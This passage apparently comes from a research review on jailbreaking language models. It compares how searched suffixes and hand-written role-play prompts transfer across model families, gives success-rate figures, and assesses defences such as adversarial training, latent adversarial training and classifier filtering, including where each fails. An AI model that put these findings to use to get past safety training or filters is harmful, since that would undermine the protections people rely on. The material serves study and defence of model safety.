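| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The attacks transferred to larger models in the same family but hardly at all to other developers' models. Text made for many tasks was weaker on the source model but kept 76% of its success rate on Qwen3-32B, compared with 40% for text made for one task. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a search over many tasks has less room to exploit quirks. However, the planted text always included the attacker's instruction in plain words, which sometimes works without any searched tokens, so the suffixes may not account for all the successes within the Qwen family.

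### How well hand-written prompts carry over

Hand-written prompts should transfer more easily, because they rely on abilities that most chat models share, such as following instructions and playing a role, but the evidence is mixed. A few of the prompts Shen and colleagues collected worked very well on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and an old role-play template still worked on DeepSeek-V3. However, the best role-play prompt in *Jailbroken* usually worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3, and popular templates almost never worked on Llama 3.

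*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (2025) reports that 64.1% of the prompts that succeeded on GPT-4 also succeeded on Claude 2, and more than half succeeded on Mistral and Vicuna. GCG's four suffixes together had reached only 2.1% on Claude 2, but the two figures are not comparable because the 2.1% covers all the requests, while the 64.1% covers only prompts that had already worked on GPT-4. These models are also long out of date.

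Readable prompts written by a model can also fail to transfer. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, model-written injections that posed as orders from an authority often worked at once on Qwen3-4B but largely failed on GPT-5, where the successful injections fitted in with the user's task. A hand-written prompt also becomes less useful once it is popular enough for developers to block it, while few people will have seen a newly searched suffix.

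### Training models against attacks

The obvious way to make a model resist an attack is to train it on examples, and this works best if the attacks are new at each stage, because the model's weaknesses change as it learns. For image classifiers, this takes little computation. Jain and colleagues note that even strong training of this kind uses fewer than ten gradient steps per attack, while a token search needs thousands of model runs. At the 20 minutes per request that *HarmBench* reports for GCG, making 10,000 new attacks would occupy one A100 chip for 139 days. The difficulty of token search therefore helps protect models from attackers, but it also makes it slow for developers to train models to resist these attacks.

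One option that takes less compute is to train against continuous perturbations. The program uses a few gradient steps to find small changes to the model's embeddings or internal state, and the model learns to refuse despite them. Latent adversarial training works this way. In Li and colleagues' tests, it stopped most automated attacks, but people usually got past it. Small changes to the internal state may cover the effects of many searched suffixes but not those of a conversation that puts the model in a quite different state.

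Another option is to train on a fixed collection of known attacks. Jain and colleagues trained a small Llama model on data that included prompts written by human red teamers, paired with refusals. GCG's success rate was 96% with or without these prompts in the training data, and 95% when they further trained a model that had already learned to follow instructions. These experiments are a poor test of how well such training generalises, because the models had barely learned to refuse at all. After the training, they still complied with 89% to 94% of harmful requests that had no suffix. A stronger attempt to discourage harmful answers made the model repeat the same token over and over.

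*HarmBench* provides better evidence. It trained a model on a continually updated pool of GCG attacks, and the model resisted GCG but remained vulnerable to prompts in ordinary language.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, argue that a fixed defensive text or vector added to every prompt cannot cope with the variety of attacks, so they adapt the defence to each prompt. They leave the chat model unchanged and train a small network to read the model's internal state partway through processing the prompt. The network then produces a vector that steers the model towards a refusal or a helpful answer. In tests with hand-written prompts, PAIR and several token searches, they report that this clearly outperformed fixed defences, especially on models with weak safety training and on harmless requests that sound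 harmful. The search methods tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so it is less clear how well the defence would work against newer methods or attackers who can adapt to it.

Angell and colleagues doubt that training the model can solve the problem, because an attacker can build an imitation of it from its harmless answers alone and search for jailbreak prompts on the imitation. They recommend checking prompts and replies with separate classifiers, which developers can inspect and update without retraining the model.
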